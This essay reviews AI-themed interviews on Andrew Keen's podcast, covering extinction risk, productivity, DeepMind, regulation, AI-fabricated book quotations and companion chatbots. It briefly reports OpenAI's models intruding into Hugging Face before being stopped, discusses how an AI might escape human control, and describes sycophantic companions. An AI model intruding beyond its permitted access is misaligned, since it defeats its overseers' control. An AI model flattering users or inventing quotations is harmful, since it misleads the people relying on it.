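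Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go further. They appeared on episode 2531, which, judging by its number, aired around mid-May 2025, when their book *The AI Con* came out. They hold that AI isn't intelligent, according to AI for All Tomorrows' *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna* (2025). They regard "superintelligence" and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as myths that distract from present harms. In 2026 their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered such harms in detail, including Seattle's use of AI on emergency calls and a 24-hour strike by journalists at ProPublica. These subjects deserve attention, but the fear of superintelligence could be correct even if it distracts people from them.

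### Geoffrey Hinton and "AI mothers"

Hinton had no book to promote when he came on the show in mid-August 2025. He had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, and he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Journalists often repeat the figure, as Fortune (2026) did in September. Hinton's explanation of it, which Keen reports in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, is less well known. He said the number "means nobody's got a clue what's going to happen", except that the chance is more than 1 percent and less than 99.

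That's an odd use of a number, since somebody with no idea has no more reason to say 15 percent than 50. In practice it may not matter much. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 2 percent chance of crashing, so a person needs to be very confident that the extinction risk is tiny before ignoring it. Becker's point about intelligence isn't strong enough to justify that confidence.

Hinton distinguishes the near-term danger that people may use AI to attack banks, design viruses or carry out surveillance from the later danger that AI may stop needing people. He compares the situation to seeing an alien fleet through a telescope. In 2025 he expected superintelligence within 5 to 20 years. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that it was closer than expected, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He doesn't quite regret his part, because he thinks the technology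 would have arrived perhaps a week later without him. In a book extract in Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright recalls that Hinton was an "ebullient advocate" for neural networks when he interviewed him in 1983. Wright now calls him a "somber sage" who holds out hope only if people take the prospect of extinction seriously.

He proposes giving AI maternal instincts. He doubts that people can keep something smarter than themselves submissive, and a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a more powerful being takes care of a weaker one. But evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, and nobody knows how to train it into a machine or check that the training has worked. Even if it did work, the AI would make the decisions, as a mother does, and people, unlike a baby, might never outgrow their dependence on it. They would survive without being in control,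 which still counts as an existential risk.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, came out on September 16, 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody could choose the goals a superintelligence would end up with, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them. Keen doesn't seem to have interviewed either author about the book. The show's listing for that week has interviews about Greenland, billionaires, millennials, the human brain and prisons. He may have had one of them on at another time, but no such episode is easy to find. This gap is unfortunate because Keen's listeners could hear from Becker, who criticises Yudkowsky, but apparently not from Yudkowsky himself. Becker's book begins with Yudkowsky's ideas, as Farrell (2025) notes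 in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*.

### Were the capabilities overhyped?

Becker told Tech Policy Press that he sent off his final edits two or three days before the November 2024 election, so he was judging the AI of 2024. His claim that its capabilities were overhyped did not hold up in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

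Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Human experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel. The proofs are valid whether or not people call this intelligence, and some of the problems had gone unsolved for decades, although Becker called AI systems "solutions in search of a problem".

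AI's uneven abilities do give Becker some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. These results fit his view that intelligence isn't one thing, but they don't show that superintelligence is a fantasy.

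The results don't settle the extinction question, because the argument for extinction has at least two more steps. A very capable AI would have to pursue something incompatible with human survival, and people would have to be unable to stop it. A mathematical proof is evidence for neither, since a system could be brilliant at mathematics and still do only what people ask and be easy to switch off. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is more relevant, but OpenAI caught and stopped it, so both sides can cite it. The results of 2026 do remove the easiest reason for not worrying, which was that AI wasn't much good. A sceptic now has to argue that powerful AI will be harmless or controllable, not just that AI is overhyped.

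### Carl Benedikt Frey on productivity

Frey, an Oxford economist, raised a different doubt when he came on in September 2025 to discuss *How Progress Ends*. He accepts that digital technology seems magical, but says it has done surprisingly little for productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. In Keen's summary of his explanation, lasting growth comes from new industries, as when the car created new suppliers and trades. Computers have mostly automated work that people were already doing, and Frey expects AI to do the same. He thinks new industries need many independent firms making different bets. The Soviet Union, which lacked such firms, could scale up existing technology but failed when it had to invent.

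The latest American figures fit his view. Output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That's close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, but Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not it raises productivity.

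There is similar evidence from programming, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

But it's early to conclude that Frey is right about AI. By his own account, steam took a century to show its full economic effect and electricity took four decades. ChatGPT is only four years old. AI that finds new mathematics is also doing more than automating existing work, though proving a theorem is far from creating an industry. And slow productivity growth would do little to reassure Hinton, since a technology can be dangerous without making anybody richer, as nuclear weapons are.

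### Keen, the naysayer

A week before Frey's interview, Keen had argued with Teare about whether $3 trillion of investment in AI made sense. Teare called it "predestined". He expected AI to add $20 trillion to the world's GDP by 2035, which at a multiple of 20 would create $400 trillion in company value. He also predicted economic growth of 20 percent a year. Keen, who counted himself among the "traditional tech naysayers", thought the argument added up to "about $3 trillion worth of madness", though he played down his own expertise.

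He had a point about the arithmetic. Investors may pay 20 times a company's yearly profits, but GDP also includes wages and much else. If a tenth of the extra $20 trillion in output became profit, investors would value it at $40 trillion at that multiple. That is still far more than $3 trillion, so Teare's case depends on whether the economy produces the extra $20 trillion.

Teare also said that the investment couldn't fail as a whole, because trained models keep their value when their owners go bankrupt, like the Channel Tunnel, which outlived its financial collapse. But a language model is out of date within a year or two, while a tunnel lasts for generations. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, which makes "predestined" sound rash, though it doesn't prove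 Keen right.

Keen is sceptical about the industry, but he doesn't think everyone who warns against it is insincere. In an undated episode, possibly from before 2025, he and Teare discussed the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who claims that an organised "Panic Campaign" is spreading the idea of an AI apocalypse. She counts Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, among those driving it. Teare took the claim seriously enough to devote his newsletter to it, but Keen was "not so sure". Weiss-Blatt then joined them, and Keen conceded that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

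That seems about right. People who believe in a danger organise and raise money, and this is no evidence that the danger is invented. Weiss-Blatt's own arguments can be thin. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she objects to a documentary that puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Nobody could dismiss Hinton that way. Keen saves his scorn for the people running the companies. In another undated set of notes, he calls Amodei, Altman and Musk "adolescents" and wonders when they will grow up.

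## 2026: a biography of Demis Hassabis, and books on truth and companionship

Keen doesn't count Demis Hassabis among the adolescents. On April 9, 2026, in episode 2865, he interviewed the British journalist Sebastian Mallaby about *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis and a history of DeepMind. The New Yorker had just run an unflattering profile of Sam Altman, and Keen says Mallaby sees Hassabis as the "anti-Altman". Keen On's *The Many Faces of AI* supports this mostly with details of Hassabis's personal life. He has run DeepMind for sixteen years, still lives in the same house in north London, drives a ten-year-old car and spends his spare money on Liverpool season tickets.

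Hassabis talked to Mallaby for more than thirty hours in the back room of a pub. A biographer with that much access may go easy on his subject, but Mallaby also drew on people with reason to disagree with Hassabis, including Sutskever, Hinton, and Suleyman, who has fallen out with him.

Hassabis tells a story about the attic on Russell Square where DeepMind started in 2010. Nearby was the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, and Keen calls this the perfect metaphor for DeepMind as a modern Manhattan Project. The metaphor is less comfortable than he suggests, because Szilard pushed for an American bomb out of fear of a German one, then petitioned unsuccessfully in 1945 against using it on Japan without warning.

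### Good people and larger forces

Szilard's story illustrates Mallaby's main argument in the interview. Sometimes things go wrong because a bad or foolish person is in charge, and a better one would fix the problem. At other times a good person tries hard but can't overcome larger forces, so replacing that person would change little. Mallaby thinks Hassabis is in the second position. Hassabis wants to make AI safe, but the race between American and Chinese laboratories makes that nearly impossible. Mallaby blames governments more than any individual, because only they can make everybody slow down together and they have not intervened.

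Hassabis's failed attempt to separate DeepMind from Google fits this account. But he is also one of the larger forces, because competition between his models and Altman's is part of the reason that neither man can slow down.

The argument also makes the "anti-Altman" comparison much less important than it looks in Keen's notes, where most of the first three takeaways describe Hassabis himself. If the race would defeat anybody, a decent head of a laboratory makes the public little safer than a slippery one, and Altman has the same excuse. Character might still matter in smaller ways, for example in whether a chief executive lobbies for or against regulation. Keen, whose wife is a senior lawyer at Google, ends his essay by hoping that "Decent Demis" can bring Kantian ethics to the race for AGI, even though Mallaby had just explained why character won't be enough.

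Jamie Metzl, a technology futurist and novelist, put this more bluntly about two weeks later. He had written *The AI Ten Commandments* with GPT-5, in five or six thousand exchanges. He told Keen that relying on AI executives to do the right thing voluntarily, "even Dario, even Demis", is "a terrible strategy", because some companies will always see an opportunity. So he added an eleventh commandment: governments must regulate world-changing technologies and hold their makers accountable.

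Keen wasn't impressed by the first ten, which recommend virtues such as compassion, honesty and living in harmony with nature. He said most of them were available from a local Buddhist centre. Metzl partly conceded the point, but argued that people have to state a goal before they can reach it, and pointed out that Kant proposed a league of peace in 1795 and the UN Charter followed in 1945. That is a reasonable argument for writing down principles, though a 150-year wait would be alarming in the case of governing AI.

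### What governments did next

The US government has done a good deal since Mallaby's complaint. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare reports one view that this is a licensing system in practice.

On September 29, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. The accord covers less than its name suggests, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters, Google and five other companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but the minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January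 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a standard to audit against, and they will be working for the companies they audit.

So the claim that governments fail to intervene is out of date, but the events of June support Mallaby's deeper point. One government department took a competitor's best models off the market, which Hassabis could never have done however good his intentions. It is harder to judge whether the department acted mainly for safety. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about how it tests models, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

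Mallaby worried most about the race between the United States and China, and that part has changed little because an American accord doesn't bind Chinese laboratories. The two governments did agree in September to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

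By then Mallaby was discussing "AI nonproliferation", in KSFR's *The Race for Superintelligence* (2026). The term comes from nuclear treaties, and by Suleyman's tests it suits chips better than software. Britain's prime minister also seems concerned about the danger of AI, judging by spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), in which the columnist Andrew Orlowski mocks him for wanting to save the world from a killer AI "that doesn't exist".

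### Steven Rosenbaum's invented quotations

A few days before interviewing Mallaby, Keen talked to Steven Rosenbaum, an author and filmmaker, about *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* in episode 2862. The book covers deepfakes, misinformation and hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce as fluently as true ones. In a description that Kirkus Reviews quotes, the publisher, BenBella's Matt Holt imprint, promised an account of how robots replace the "messy, beautiful middle" of truth with something "cold, confident, and designed to serve soulless AI".

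The book came out on May 12, about a month after the interview. On May 19, Benjamin Mullin of The New York Times reported that it contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026). One had the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror that reflects "our own morality back at us". According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Swisher told Mullin she "never said that" and thought it made her sound as if she had "a stick up my butt". The book also misquoted Lisa Feldman Barrett, a professor at Northeastern University.

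Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and began his own investigation, according to a Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. He had disclosed in his acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He told the Times that this didn't excuse the errors, took full responsibility and promised to correct future editions, according to The Daily Beast.

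By November, when Rosenbaum talked to Harbinger (2026) in *How AI Reshapes Reality (and Our Trust in It)*, the handful of errors had grown to about 20, all missed by some 30 people who worked on the book. He had by then paid for a page-by-page correction and brought out a revised edition. He still uses AI to write, and told one interviewer that he would sooner give up writing than stop. Neither BenBella nor Keen appears to have addressed the errors since, BenBella in a public statement or Keen on the show. Keen can't have known about them in April, but a second interview would probably have been better than the first.

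Rosenbaum also said that the errors do not "diminish the larger questions" his book raises. An exasperated columnist at ArcaMax replied that they do diminish the book and its author. Both are right, and the episode illustrates one of those larger questions better than a chapter on deepfakes could. An invented quotation is among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone can search for the words or ask the person supposedly quoted, such as Kara Swisher. Rosenbaum now recommends opening every link and finding the exact words on the page. Thirty people with an interest in the book's accuracy didn't do this, or didn't do it enough. AI companies also rely on people to check what their systems produce, often in code and research, where mistakes are much harder to see and there is no quoted person to ask.

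### Victoria Hetherington on AI companions

Victoria Hetherington, a novelist in Toronto, was more worried about people who know they are talking to a machine and gradually stop minding. She discussed *The Friend Machine*, her book about AI companionship, in episode 2878, on April 19. The book began with an incident at Replika, a company that sells AI companions. One night in 2023 its developers changed some code, and the next morning thousands of users who were accustomed to affection got cold, clinical replies. Hetherington noticed that they were grieving.

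Hetherington interviewed experts, then spent months winning the trust of chatbot users. Some had held wedding ceremonies with their chatbots. One woman edited herself into photographs with her companion, and a truck driver in his sixties brought his to the interview. Most didn't want anyone to find them. Hetherington told Keen that she felt sad after every interview, "because it's not real".

Her main worry is what she calls "moral deskilling". People learn to deal with others by putting up with friends who get tired, disagree and stay angry, and a companion that never says no doesn't give them that practice. AI researchers call telling users what they want to hear "sycophancy", and most laboratories treat it as a fault to train out of a model. Hetherington says it is the product that romance companies sell. In early 2025, after arguments with friends, she talked to ChatGPT for longer than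 she should have, until it called her "sweetheart" and invited her to sit beside it.

Interviews like these can't show whether chatbots cause loneliness or attract people who are already lonely. Hetherington accepts that the loneliness came first, and she thinks the truck driver, who is isolated and looks after his sick mother, may be no worse off for having his companion. The Replika incident supports a firmer conclusion, that a company can alter or remove the most important relationship in somebody's life overnight and without asking. It could presumably also use that relationship to sell things or change votes.

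Hetherington wants tighter regulation and wouldn't let anyone under 18 use the technology. Replika used to accept users from 13. An age limit wouldn't help the adults in her book, and it's hard to think of a rule that would. Hinton hopes that AI can learn to care about people as a mother does. Judging by the people in Hetherington's book, many will believe that AI cares about them long before anyone can check.

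### Teare's answers

The day before Hetherington's interview, in episode 2877, Teare said that AI is not dangerous at all, even in the wrong hands. As Keen paraphrased him, the only danger is believing that AI is dangerous. Teare was annoyed by a 45-minute video from The Economist about how to control the five men who run AI. He thought that judging the industry by its chief executives was like judging a film by its star's personality. He blamed the fear on the media and on executives who indulge it. He also noted that Americans trust AI least of all, according to Stanford's AI Index, while the Chinese, who have more reason for economic optimism, trust it more. But trust is a poor measure of safety, as Rosenbaum's trust in his chatbots shows.

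Teare then compared the executives' characters, which he had accused The Economist of doing. He praised Hassabis for admitting risks and explaining what he does about them. He said Amodei uses talk of doom to pitch for government backing without government control. A few weeks earlier, Teare had appeared on episode 2835, "Why Dario Amodei Might Be the 21st Century's First Real Leader".

A bigger problem with Teare's position is that he seems to use the word "dangerous" only for harm that the technology does by itself, and to treat what its owners might do with it as a matter of economics. In the same conversation he said that 75 percent of venture capital investment goes to five companies, and that two to five companies could end up with all the money and power. Most people would call that outcome dangerous. Teare himself called the question of how society would benefit the most important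 of the era.

Teare and Keen also devoted an episode to Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Amodei describes AI's existential dangers in the essay but rejects the view that doom is inevitable. Teare compared Amodei to a teenager from a religious family who believes in waiting until marriage, "but he wants to have sex now and feels guilty about it". Keen agreed that Amodei wants to have his cake and eat it.

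It's a good joke, and it is odd for a man to warn of catastrophe while building the thing he warns about. But the adolescence in Amodei's title is humanity's, as it acquires powers it may not be mature enough to handle, and the joke reduces this to one man's conscience. Amodei's answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful people had better be among those building it. Every company in a race can give that answer, and it may be wrong. Whether it's wrong depends on whether one laboratory's restraint would slow the others, the question Mallaby raised.

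Teare was more interesting on work. A week after Hetherington's interview, he told Keen that the jobs most likely to last are those where the human is the product, such as nursing, therapy, teaching and live performance. Hetherington's book makes this less reassuring, because her subjects have found a substitute for human company that many of them prefer. Teare also quoted Altman on his favourite outcome for AI, in which everybody gets much richer and inequality grows.

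In May Teare went further and imagined a society where nobody has to work, necessities are plentiful and government shrinks until people hardly notice it. Keen told him, "That sounds incredibly boring" (Keen On America, *That Sounds Incredibly Boring*, 2026). Boredom is a weak objection to a world in which everyone is warm and fed. A stronger one is that somebody has to make the owners of the machines share what the machines produce, and a government that small couldn't do it. Teare said that one can be confident in technology's potential but not in human decisions. People will decide who gets the benefits, so his confidence in the technology doesn't justify much confidence in the result.

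Mallaby had given Keen a better picture of life after machines overtake people. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, some professionals retired. Others used the program as a tutor and found patterns that nobody had seen in centuries of play. Mallaby thinks only the second response is worthwhile, and Hassabis agrees. It is certainly more attractive, but Go players have an audience that still pays to watch humans play. Few people would pay to watch a human translate a contract, so the example may not apply to that kind of work.

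In May, Keen thought that both the doomers and the optimists were probably wrong. He had recently interviewed the podcaster Patrick Wyman, who thinks history is mostly unintended, and he and Teare discussed Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted in the 1970s that population growth would soon exhaust the Earth's resources. Keen called AI "just one chapter in our history" and the hysteria about it ridiculous. But that description of AI is also a forecast, so we should doubt it too if forecasts are as unreliable as he says.

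### Spirits and aliens

Teare had also predicted that religion would make a comeback as work, and the company it provides, disappeared. In November Keen found some loose early evidence for this when he interviewed Sam Kestenbaum, who had written for *Harper's* about Americans who say they summon spirits through ChatGPT. They believe the spirits were always there, and that a chatbot reaches them as a Ouija board does, only faster. Most don't think the machine itself is alive. Keen decided that AI was offering a digital replica of traditional faith, "the dawn of an LLM old age".

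Keen was more open to novelty in September, in episode 3028, with the critic Adam Kirsch, whose book *We Want to Believe* explains how belief in aliens went mainstream. Kirsch doesn't believe in flying saucers, but thinks they give people words for experiences once described as miracles or demons. Keen suggested that aliens might already be here, because people had built them in the form of AI. Kirsch agreed that AI is a kind of nonhuman mind that doesn't experience the world as people do. "We might have invented the aliens that we've been looking for", he told Keen. Hinton had made the same comparison on the show a year earlier as a warning, but Keen and Kirsch were more curious about what meeting the aliens would mean.
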